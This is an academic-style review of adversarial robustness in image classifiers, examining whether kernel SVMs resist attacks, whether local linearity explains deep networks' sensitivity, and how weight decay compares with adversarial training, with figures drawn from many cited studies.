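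SPSA was always the weaker attack on the exact kernels, but that is not enough to support Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that these kernels show no masking. SPSA estimates the slope from nudges of at most 0.001, so it detects almost no change where the score is flat, and where the true gradient points away from the boundary, its estimate does too. It would have failed in the one-dimensional example above for the same reason as the gradient attack. Both attacks also use a loss that depends on differences between class scores, which Han and Rubinstein warn have the same flaw as the scores themselves. Their ratio attack would have been a useful addition.

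The SPSA check also covers only the three greyscale data sets, not SVHN or CIFAR-10, and the published ten-class comparison for Gaussian logistic regression leaves out KMNIST, the data set that produced the 73.4 per cent figure. The adversarially trained version was checked on KMNIST, where its accuracy was 85.2 per cent under SPSA at 20/255 and 82.4 per cent under the gradient attack. This is some reassurance, but the penalty in that model flattens the score around the training images, and SPSA cannot detect such flattening.

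### The advantage shrinks on photographs

Yadav and colleagues write in their main text that kernel models are "consistently more robust" than both fully connected networks and LeNet on CIFAR-10, but the sentences that follow don't support this. The kernel models beat fully connected networks on four of five pairs of classes, by up to 4 per cent. LeNet did about as well as the kernel models under a Euclidean limit and better under a per-pixel limit.

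The evidence in the appendix is narrow. It covers only five two-class problems, such as airplanes against frogs and deer against trucks, and its kernel models are all forms of ridge regression rather than SVMs. The results are consistent with those from 2015, when curved boundaries helped a great deal on digits but hardly at all on photographs.

On SVHN, a Gaussian kernel model with a length scale of 0.05 classified 62.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 34.4 per cent. When Yadav and colleagues let the model learn which directions in the input to magnify, based on how strongly its score depended on them, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 82.5 per cent but robust accuracy fell to 21.3 per cent. Whitening the inputs of a linear SVM had a similar effect.

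Kernel methods did not always do better on tables of personal or business data either. On Adult, a census data set, kernel ridge regression kept 40.0 per cent accuracy at the largest budget, while a fully connected network kept 60.0 per cent.

### An earlier study that found kernels fragile

Yadav and colleagues cite Wang's (2021) master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, as the closest earlier work, and describe it as finding that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels are not robust. Wang reports that kernel classifiers and neural networks are non-robust in similar ways. Wang also argues that ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy are more likely than not to conflict, so anyone who wants a robust classifier has to aim for it through the choice of model family or training objective.

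Yadav and colleagues attribute their more favourable results to the Laplacian kernel and to proper tuning of the Gaussian one. Both could matter, and a Gaussian kernel that is too wide does behave like a linear model. But the two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because one tests whether kernels are robust and the other whether they are more robust than networks. On FashionMNIST at 20/255, a Gaussian SVM keeps 8.3 per cent accuracy, which is far above LeNet's 0.2 per cent but still so low that few people would call the SVM robust.

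### What the width says about linearity

The length-scale results provide little evidence against linearity, even though a shorter scale makes the boundary more flexible. Yadav and colleagues trained no model with a linear kernel, and their clearest trend was for the Laplacian kernel, which never becomes linear. When σ is large, this kernel approaches 1 − ‖x − x′‖/σ, which still gives a curved boundary. Only the Gaussian kernel approaches a linear SVM, and its trend was irregular.

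Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, compared linear and RBF SVMs directly. They fitted a statistical model to each class of real images and drew new images from these models, so that they could calculate the most accurate classifier possible. They then trained both kinds of SVM on the new images and measured the average Euclidean change needed to alter a label.

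| Classes | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Most accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 6 | 1.09 | 2.69 | 2.98 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 1.02 | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Faces, smiling or not | 0.58 | 2.23 | 3.14 |
| Faces, with or without glasses | 0.50 | 2.39 | 3.89 |

An RBF kernel that was too wide performed much like the linear SVM, as the approximation predicts. The RBF SVMs also outperformed the linear SVM on photographs of faces and on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Curved boundaries had done less well on photographs in 2015.

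However, the averages include only successful attacks. Even with no limit on the size of the change, the attack failed on 4 to 8 per cent of the digits for the RBF SVM and on none for the linear one. Some masking therefore remained. Richardson and Weiss had chosen the narrowest kernel that kept accuracy high, which makes masking more likely. They checked some results with a second, stronger attack and found similar distances.

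The penalty is a bigger problem for the comparison. Richardson and Weiss used C = 1 for the RBF SVM but did not report C for the linear SVM, for which the software's default is also 1. In Tanay and Griffin's experiment on 3s and 7s, a linear SVM with C = 1 had only about 35 per cent of the largest possible mean distance. If the same were true of the 0s and 6s, a stronger penalty could raise the linear SVM's distance from 1.09 to about 3, more than the RBF SVM's 2.69, though probably with more errors.

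## Is linearity what makes deep networks sensitive?

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models to argue that deep networks are fragile because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity. In later measurements, large image networks stopped behaving linearly after changes smaller than one step of an 8-bit image, and networks trained to resist attacks were no less linear than ordinary ones.

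### The argument and its first evidence

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Linear models with many inputs are sensitive to small changes.
- Deep networks behave almost linearly around their inputs.
- Therefore linearity makes deep networks sensitive.

The claim about linear models holds for some data but not all, as the half-black, half-white images showed. To support the claim about networks, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to how engineers design them. A common building block is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Such units are easy to train because they are mostly linear. Engineers also tune the older sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, to stay mainly in their nearly linear middle range.

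If networks are nearly linear, an attack designed for linear models should work on them. On a network, the fast gradient sign method shifts each pixel according to the sign of the loss gradient at the image instead of the sign of the weight. With a change of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST, a maxout network (another piecewise linear design) misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. With a change of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 per cent of the altered images. For one digit, the ten class scores rose and fell in nearly straight segments as the size of the change varied.

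A shallow RBF network provides a contrast because it predicts a class with confidence only near a learned centre. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits under attack, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. Attempts to build deeper models of this kind failed because every model that resisted attack also had a high training error.

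These results are good evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny, isolated pockets, but weaker evidence that linearity causes them. A one-step attack succeeds whenever the score falls far enough, whether or not it falls linearly. The attack still fooled the RBF network more than half the time, and it may have missed errors that a better attack would have found, since narrow kernels can make gradients useless to an attacker.

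### Three claims that often merge

In this debate, "linearity" can refer to three different properties:

- A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so a single perturbation can work on many inputs.
- A locally linear network has a nearly constant slope around each input. The slope can differ between inputs, and it can be large or small.
- A network with large gradients has a score that changes quickly at the input, compared with the size of the score. The slope need not stay constant.

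Suppose a network gives an image a score of 5, and an attacker moves the image a distance t in the most damaging direction. Three possible ways for the score to fall are:

| Score after a move of t | Linear? | Steepness at the image | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 − 50t | yes | 50 | 0.1 |
| 5 − 0.5t | yes | 0.5 | 10 |
| 5 − 500t² | no | 0 | 0.1 |

Two of these scores are linear, but their boundaries' distances from the image differ by a factor of 100. The curved score has zero gradient at the image, yet its boundary is as close as that of the steep linear score. Local linearity therefore neither makes a network sensitive nor protects it.

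*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) studies ways of altering images so that networks learn little of use from them, and argues that such images make networks more linear. It measures linearity by the drop in accuracy under the fast gradient sign method. But accuracy would also drop if the gradients grew without the network becoming more linear, so using this measure means assuming the link between linearity and sensitivity that needs to be tested.

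### Following a network along a line

A ReLU network is linear within each of a huge number of small regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to list every region that a straight line crosses. Along the line, the input to a first-layer unit changes steadily from a value q at one end to r at the other. If the input changes sign, the unit switches on or off at that point, which is a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. The method finds all these points for one layer, then repeats the calculation for the next layer within each segment between them.

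They applied it to lines from test images to the same images after a successful fast gradient sign attack. The lines crossed many regions, whereas each would have stayed in one if the network were linear over that distance. For normally trained networks on one of their two image data sets, the attack direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a random direction. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so in about a quarter of cases the attack direction crossed no more regions than a random one.

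Crossing many regions matters only if the slope changes appreciably between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line and found an average difference of more than 250 per cent. They conclude that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result does rule out a nearly constant gradient, but the attack's effect on the score depends only on the slope in the attack's direction, and the gradient can gain large components at right angles to that direction without changing this slope.

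In *How Local Is Local Enough?* (November 2026), Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues took measurements along particular directions for image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They increased the size of a change until the squared distance that the features moved was about 10 per cent off the linear prediction, or until the features moved in a clearly different direction from the predicted one. They measured size in grey levels, where one grey level is a typical change of 1/255 per pixel value. For seven trained encoders and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the linear prediction failed at a median of 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels in random directions. For comparison, rounding an image to 8 bits introduces an error of about 0.29 grey levels.

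In the direction where an encoder was most sensitive, the prediction usually failed even sooner, and the features moved less than predicted. For a change of about one grey level, the median squared movement was at most 3.2 per cent of the prediction, so the features moved less than a fifth as far as they would have in a linear encoder with the same slope. Non-linearity therefore dampens these encoders' response to the changes that should affect them most.

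The linear approximation does better over the very short distances at which labels start to change. The first step of *DeepFool* would change every label if the classifier were linear. On four ImageNet classifiers, this step had a median size of 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels. It changed between 8.5 and 39.4 per cent of labels, but typically closed the gap between the two class scores by 66 to 94 per cent of the predicted amount. So these classifiers are roughly linear for most of the way to the nearest boundary, but not over a whole grey level, the size of the change in Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known demonstration on a photograph.

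Szymkowiak and colleagues also provide evidence that a one-step attack can work without linearity. They examined ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, which moves an image by 0.357 grey levels along the sign of a gradient. The quantity ODIN targets typically changed by only 31 to 64 per cent of the predicted amount, but it changed in the predicted direction, which is mainly what an attacker needs, for at least 97.8 per cent of images.

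If networks were linear, attacks that take many small steps would have little advantage over a single step. In practice, many-step attacks do more damage, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt the linear explanation.

### A flat boundary without a linear score

A classifier can have a nonlinear score and still have a flat decision boundary. For example, the cube of a linear score is nonlinear, but it is zero in exactly the same places. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that a nearly flat boundary close to the data is enough to make a classifier sensitive to adversarial changes but stable under random noise. They trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and could fool them on about 90 per cent of test images. For each of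 those images, they tried 2,000 random changes up to five times as large as the adversarial one. Only 2.57 per cent of the images changed label under any of these random changes.

With random changes up to ten times as long, the figure rose to 40.57 per cent, far more than a flat boundary would produce. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change ten times the distance to a flat boundary crosses it about 15 times in a billion, so 2,000 attempts should succeed on roughly one image in 33,000. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the distances measured by the attack were too long. If they were about 60 per cent too long, that would explain the result at ten times the length, but not the 2.57 per cent at five times, unless the error was much larger for some images.

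### Robust networks are not less linear

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2020), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, found that adversarial training made networks more linear around CIFAR-10 images. They moved away from each image in random and adversarial directions and measured how far the features of the last hidden layer departed from the linear prediction. The features departed much less in adversarially trained networks, at least up to the size of the perturbations used in training. If linearity caused sensitivity, training a network to resist attacks should have made it less linear.

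Adversarial training also made the features less responsive. Roth and colleagues measured how strongly a network magnifies small changes in each direction at 200 test images and their adversarial counterparts. Attacks tended to follow the directions of greatest magnification, and adversarial training greatly reduced that magnification. The researchers proved that one form of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the largest magnification, provided the budget is so small that no unit switches on or off. The SVM's penalty is linked to an attacker's budget in a similar way, but the network's penalty applies to its slope at each training image. A seven-layer network trained with such a penalty resisted attacks as well as an adversarially trained one.

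Other evidence supports this. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear regions along a line of the same length. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) links a fall in the number of regions late in training to a rise in robustness, but cautions that its theory may not fully explain the connection.

Some researchers even add linearity on purpose. *SORA* (2026) describes one such method, ELLE (Rocamora et al., 2024). ELLE picks two random points near a training image and a third point between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value on a straight line between the losses at the other two. This helps prevent a failure of fast adversarial training in which a network learns to resist one-step attacks but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. One-step attacks are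 reliable only when the loss is close to linear, so the penalty keeps the attack used in training effective.

Szymkowiak and colleagues found no such gain in linearity. They measured ImageNet networks adversarially trained with Euclidean budgets from 0.03 to 5. The linear prediction failed at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels whatever the budget, about the same as without adversarial training. But the mean squared slope fell by a factor of about 1,700 over this range, so the typical slope became roughly 41 times smaller.

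The two studies measure linearity differently, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Roth and colleagues report the absolute gap between the features and the linear prediction. If training made all the features 100 times smaller, this gap would shrink by the same factor, although the network would be no more linear. Szymkowiak and colleagues measure the gap relative to the prediction, which avoids the problem. Counting regions avoids it too, so the gain in linearity on the smaller networks is probably real.

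In both studies, adversarial training shrinks the gradients, which suggests that sensitivity comes from large gradients rather than local linearity. However, large gradients are only a partial explanation. If a network is roughly linear up to the boundary, a steep score is nearly the same thing as a close boundary, and we still need to explain why ordinary training produces such steep scores.

A deep network built from piecewise linear units need not be this sensitive. After adversarial training, a larger maxout network with the same kind of units misclassified 17.9 per cent of digits under the one-step attack, compared with 89.4 per cent without adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that deep networks can represent functions that resist attack, whereas shallow linear models cannot stay constant near each training point and still assign different outputs to different points.

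### Depth and width

Fawzi and colleagues attribute sensitivity to classifiers being too inflexible for the task. They tested this idea on networks with one, two and three hidden layers, with 50 filters per layer, trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They stopped training early where necessary so that all three networks had an error rate of about 35 per cent, then estimated the distance to the boundary with *DeepFool*.

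Adding a second layer increased the distance considerably, but a third added little. Changing the number of filters in a one-layer network made hardly any difference. Two much deeper ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, were equally sensitive, with an average perturbation of 0.3 per cent of an image's length. All the CIFAR-10 networks were also fragile, despite the gain from the second layer.

Matching the error rates makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but it probably meant that the deeper network's training stopped early, because deeper networks usually reach a given error rate sooner. Early stopping has a regularising effect, which may have produced some of the improvement.

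Depth is also a poor measure of non-linearity. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 networks with 8 to 218 layers. The distance over which the linear prediction held shrank in inverse proportion to depth before training, but was nearly the same at every depth afterwards. A second layer therefore need not help by making the response less linear. It also lets a network combine simple patterns into larger ones, which may give it better features.

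### Do perturbations made for linear SVMs fool networks?

Perturbations made for one network often fool another, and the two networks often choose the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because all networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they gave altered digits that had fooled a maxout network to a linear classifier and an RBF network. The linear classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label 54.6 per cent of the time and the RBF network 16.0 per cent. Among the digits that each model misclassified, these shares rose to 84.6 and 54.3 per cent.

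Random choices among nine wrong labels would agree only 11 per cent of the time, so the models have something in common, but it need not be linearity. A change of 0.25 per pixel can make a digit look somewhat more like another one, and any reasonable classifier would then tend to choose the same wrong label.

Charles and colleagues found that perturbations made for linear SVMs mostly do not fool networks, though they should if networks resemble linear classifiers. Besides the 50 linear SVMs described earlier, they trained 50 networks on random sets of 10,000 MNIST digits, and tried 40 perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.40 per pixel. Perturbations made for SVMs were only slightly more effective than random noise against the networks. Perturbations made for networks were much more effective than noise against the SVMs, though less effective than those made for other SVMs.

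Charles and colleagues also proved a version of this asymmetry for a simple class of two-layer ReLU networks. In these networks, the inputs with a negative label form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Moving a negative training example in the direction of any positive one eventually takes it out of the region for good. The same direction must eventually take every other negative input out too, because a closed convex region that contains an endless ray in some direction also contains the parallel ray from each of its points. This holds for all such networks that fit the training data, and for linear classifiers, whose regions are also convex. Conversely, they constructed a data set on which the hard-margin SVM's direction fails against a network. The proof does not bound how far an attacker has to move an input.

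The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a similar pattern across more kinds of model. Linear models, SVMs and decision trees were more vulnerable to perturbations made for other kinds of model, while deep networks and nearest neighbour classifiers showed some resistance.

However, perturbations can fail to transfer just because they are too small. Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, also found that perturbations made for a linear SVM had little effect on an RBF SVM or a network, using MNIST 3s and 8s. Their attack altered randomly chosen pixels a little at a time and stopped as soon as the target's label changed. That took a median of 903 steps for the linear SVM, 1,699 for the RBF SVM and 1,911 for the network, so the linear SVM's perturbations were too small for the other models. Charles and colleagues compared perturbations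 with the same budget, so their result is better evidence that the directions themselves differ.

The choice of C may also matter, since perturbations made for strongly regularised SVMs transferred better in the earlier experiment on digits. Charles and colleagues used scikit-learn's LinearSVC but don't mention the value of C. If they kept the default of 1, the weights were probably noisy, and stronger regularisation might have given perturbations that work better on networks.

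Poor transfer counts against the idea that networks resemble one shared linear classifier. It is compatible with local linearity, because a network can be linear around an image with a slope quite unlike the SVM's weights. It also doesn't show that the networks are robust, since perturbations made for other networks often made them misclassify images. Good transfer would not have proved linearity, because a nonlinear model can depend on the same features as a linear one.

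### Explanations in 2025 and 2026

The linear account is still in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls the calculation from the local slope the "cleanest explanation" of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* proposes instead that networks are sensitive because the set of inputs they assign to a concept has far too many dimensions, and that a robust network would need to reduce that number.

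Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. In small artificial models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, so the evidence that superposition makes full-sized networks sensitive is still indirect.

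## Does a weight penalty make deep networks less sensitive too?

Weight decay, the usual weight penalty for neural networks, adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. A similar penalty stops a linear SVM's boundary from turning to fit noise, so weight decay might help deep networks too. The evidence that it does is fairly weak. The most robust networks on CIFAR-10 use weight decay, but they also use adversarial training on hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

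### The overfitting hypothesis

In 2016 Tanay and Griffin suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks are of type 2, the kind that a well-chosen penalty removes from a linear SVM. They proposed that a network's boundary bends towards low-variance directions as the network fits noisy training images. Their evidence was that the perturbations that fool deep networks resemble those that fool an SVM with a large C.

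The resemblance is weak evidence because other causes could also produce noise-like patterns. Tanay and Griffin tested no networks, and they admitted that they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible, because networks usually have more adjustable parameters than training images.

They also warned, more specifically, that a squared-weight penalty prevents type 2 examples only when it acts directly on pixel weights, as their experiments with preprocessed digits had shown. In a network, only the first layer's weights multiply pixels. Later layers work on features that earlier layers have combined and rescaled, so a tiny change in the pixels may cause a large change in the features.

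### What shrinking the weights does

A small network shows the difficulty. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and no constants:

score = 2 · max(0, 2x₁) − 2 · max(0, 2x₂).

The input (3, 1) has a score of 8, and the nearest point on the boundary is (2, 2), which is 1.41 away. If we halve all four weights, the score drops to 2 but the boundary does not move. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* points out that, in general, multiplying every weight of such a network by λ multiplies its scores by λ to the power of the number of layers, which does not change any label.

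The penalty can fall without any change in the scores. With first-layer weights of 20 and second-layer weights of 0.2 and −0.2, the network computes the same function as the original, but its squared weights add up to about 800 instead of 16. Weight decay could therefore reduce the total fiftyfold without making the network less sensitive. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to a standard spread and so cancels any shrinking of the weights just before it.

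Small weights limit the gradient. The norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a change in its input. A ReLU never lengthens a change, so the length of the score's gradient is at most the product of the layer norms. In the original network the norms are 2 and 2.83, and their product is 5.66. A change of length r in the input can therefore move the score by at most 5.66r, so every input is at least |score|/5.66 from the boundary.

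For (3, 1) this guarantee is 1.41, the exact distance. For (3, −1), where the second hidden unit is off, the score is 12 and the guarantee is 2.12, but the true distance is 2.83. The guarantee is loose because the gradient at that input is only 4. Halving all the weights divides the product of the norms by four, but it also divides both scores by four, so both guarantees stay the same.

Small norms therefore help only if the scores stay high, and the training loss rewards high scores. Weight decay affects the boundary through the loss, much as C does for an SVM, because smaller scores give a few difficult images less influence on training. This is a reason to expect some benefit, but the boundary may not move away from the images in pixel space.

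### Weight decay against adversarial training

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) tested the hypothesis on networks. It began with logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s, to see how far a weight penalty could reduce the 99 per cent error that Goodfellow and colleagues had reported under attack.

| Training method | Error on unaltered digits | Error after a change of 0.25 per pixel |
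|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues' model | 1.6% | 99% |
| Squared-weight penalty, starting from the average 3 minus the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| Squared-weight penalty, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| Absolute-weight penalty, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | about 4% | about 29% |

The adversarially trained model did best against the attack used in its training. However, this training concentrated the weights on a few pixels, and an attacker could defeat the model by turning about 20 of them white. The model in the second row resisted both attacks reasonably well.

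In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network of about 185,000 parameters with and without weight decay (coefficient 0.001). They compared it with an adversarially trained WideResNet that had about 250 times as many parameters. Both versions of the small network also seem to have been trained adversarially, for the last 200 of 250 passes through the data. If so, the difference between them measures what weight decay adds to adversarial training, not what it does alone.

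Under a 20-step gradient attack, weight decay usually raised the small network's accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points at budgets below 16/255. The largest gain was 6.8 points, at 5/255. Above 16/255 the network without weight decay was more accurate, although its accuracy had already fallen to about 15 per cent.

The WideResNet was more accurate than either small network at moderate budgets, and the small network with weight decay overtook it only beyond 40/255. That small network did much better than the WideResNet when the experimenters swapped pixels at random. With 26 per cent of the pixels swapped, it classified 63.1 per cent of images correctly, compared with 31.7 per cent for the adversarially trained WideResNet and 15.4 per cent for an ordinary one. But random swapping is closer to noise than to an attack, and the networks also differ in size and design. The fairer comparison is with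 the same small network without weight decay, which did worse at every level of swapping.

In Galloway and colleagues' experiments, weight decay added a few points of robust accuracy to one small network and made that network less dependent on individual pixels. These results don't fully support their conclusion that weight decay is the sounder of the two methods.

### Weight size is not linearity

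Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained a four-layer, fully connected network on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay to test whether linearity causes adversarial examples. They treated weight decay as a way to make the network less linear, because it shrinks the "linear coefficients".

This merges regularisation and linearity, which need to stay separate. Halving the weights of the two-layer network above left its two bends in the same places, just as changing C leaves a linear SVM linear. An experiment that varies weight decay therefore tests regularisation and provides little evidence about linearity.

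Li and colleagues attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method at a range of strengths. The accuracy curves for different amounts of weight decay crossed repeatedly, and the researchers acknowledged that they did not show that linearity caused the loss of accuracy. The confidence curves were well separated, and networks with less weight decay were more confident in their answers. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that linearity produces high confidence in wrong labels.

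The confidence result would be expected even if weight decay had no effect on the boundary. If the two-layer network turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of 8 gives a confidence of 99.97 per cent. Halving all the weights reduces the score to 2 and the confidence to 88 per cent, but an attacker still needs exactly the same change to the input to alter the label. The curves do support the conclusion that larger weights make a network more confident, including when it is wrong. That matters to anyone who uses confidence to spot errors, but confidence is a different property from distance to the boundary.

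Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, instead used the Carlini–Wagner attack to estimate the Euclidean change needed to make a network classify one digit as another. They trained LeNet networks on MNIST and changed one setting at a time. To see how much the distance varied by chance, they trained 100 networks with identical settings. The mean distance was 2.28, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 between networks.

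Penalties on the weights made no significant difference, which by their standard means they shifted the mean distance by less than about 4 per cent. Some other settings had much larger effects. Randomly deleting half the input pixels during training raised the distance to 2.63, and moving the filters two pixels at a time instead of one lowered it to 1.60.

The test may have excluded the penalties most likely to help. Burkard and Lagesse discarded any network with less than 98 per cent accuracy, and in linear models trained on digits, the strongest penalties increased distance but reduced accuracy somewhat. They also estimated distances from only one representative image of each digit. The null result is reasonable evidence about mild penalties on an accurate digit network, but not about strong ones.

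### Gradient size and the number of pixels

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) examines how a network's gradients depend on image size. Its theory starts with the random weights a network has before training. Engineers scale these weights so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer, which makes a typical weight about 1/√d for a unit with d inputs. By the earlier formula ε · m · n, an attacker who changes every input by ε then shifts the unit's output by about ε · d/√d, or ε√d. Enlarging an image from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels multiplies d by 64 and the shift by eight.

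The paper proves that this growth holds at the start of training for almost any common feedforward ReLU network, whatever its depth or layout. To test whether training removes it, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels and trained a convolutional network at each size. After training, the gradients and vulnerability still grew as √d, while ordinary accuracy did not depend on image size.

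Linear SVMs behaved differently on enlarged digits, where the change needed per pixel hardly varied. One possible reason is that an SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples, whereas a network trained by gradient steps can keep part of its random initial weights. In a fully connected first layer, each plain gradient step adds multiples of the training images to the weights, so it never changes the part of the weights orthogonal to all of those images. Copying pixels creates many orthogonal directions, since any pattern that sums to zero within each block of copies is orthogonal to every image, and an attacker can still perturb images along them.

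Weight decay should help here, because it shrinks the leftover component a little at every step and nothing in the data builds it up again. Here a penalty on the network does act on pixels. The paper does not test this idea, since the "regularisation" it varies is the adversarial training budget. As that budget grew, the dependence on image size weakened and eventually vanished, at first with almost no loss of accuracy.

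Some of the paper's other results fit the overfitting hypothesis better than any evidence Tanay and Griffin had in 2016. As training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. The loss on test images began to rise after about 40 passes through the data, although accuracy kept improving, and vulnerability rose with the loss. Stopping early therefore made the networks more robust, as it did for unpenalised logistic regression on digits. Training longer raised accuracy by a few points but made the networks considerably less robust.

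### Recent work on weight decay

Researchers now often study how weight decay affects training. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found that it slows the increase in the loss's curvature during training. In convolutional networks, it also damps the oscillations that follow. But this curvature describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, whereas an attacker changes the input, so more stable training need not move the decision boundary farther from the inputs.

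*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* addresses the question more closely, but offers only indirect evidence that weight decay improves robustness. In a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on part of MNIST, the number of linear regions fell late in training, and this fall tended to come earlier with stronger weight decay. The paper links the fall to greater robustness, but both could result from longer training. If the link is real, it conflicts with Li and colleagues' assumption, because fewer regions make a network more linear.

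### How the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was reached

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 73.71 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

A variant of that network adds an operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's features. It appears to do better, with 75.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10 per cent, so RobustBench ranks the variant second. As with narrow kernels, part of the apparent gain arose because the first attack failed on some inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28 per cent as the record.

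Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading network. They generated 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, attacked each training image with ten gradient steps, and trained a very large WideResNet on the attacked images with a loss that balances ordinary and robust accuracy. They took several settings from earlier work, including a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005. They attribute the improvement to more computation and a better balance between network size and the amount of data.

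The benefit of extra images somewhat supports the overfitting hypothesis, since too little data often causes overfitting. But these gains were in networks trained adversarially. Networks trained in the ordinary way on more than a million ImageNet photographs remain very sensitive, and removing mislabelled images did not make networks robust either. Overfitting probably explains part of deep networks' sensitivity, but a larger weight penalty alone is unlikely to make them robust.

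Deep networks also lose accuracy when they are made more robust, as strongly regularised linear models did. Bunzel compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks with undefended ones. The defended networks had a mean robust accuracy of 53.44 per cent. On unaltered images, they were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended network, which reaches 99.5 per cent, and 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

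Bartoldson and colleagues predict that more data and larger networks will raise robust accuracy only slowly, to a plateau near 90 per cent. They estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. In a small study, people also scored about 90 per cent on images altered to fool that network, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. At a budget of 8/255, some of the remaining errors therefore occur on images like the 3 that an attacker has partly turned into a 7, and we should not expect any penalty or training method to remove them.
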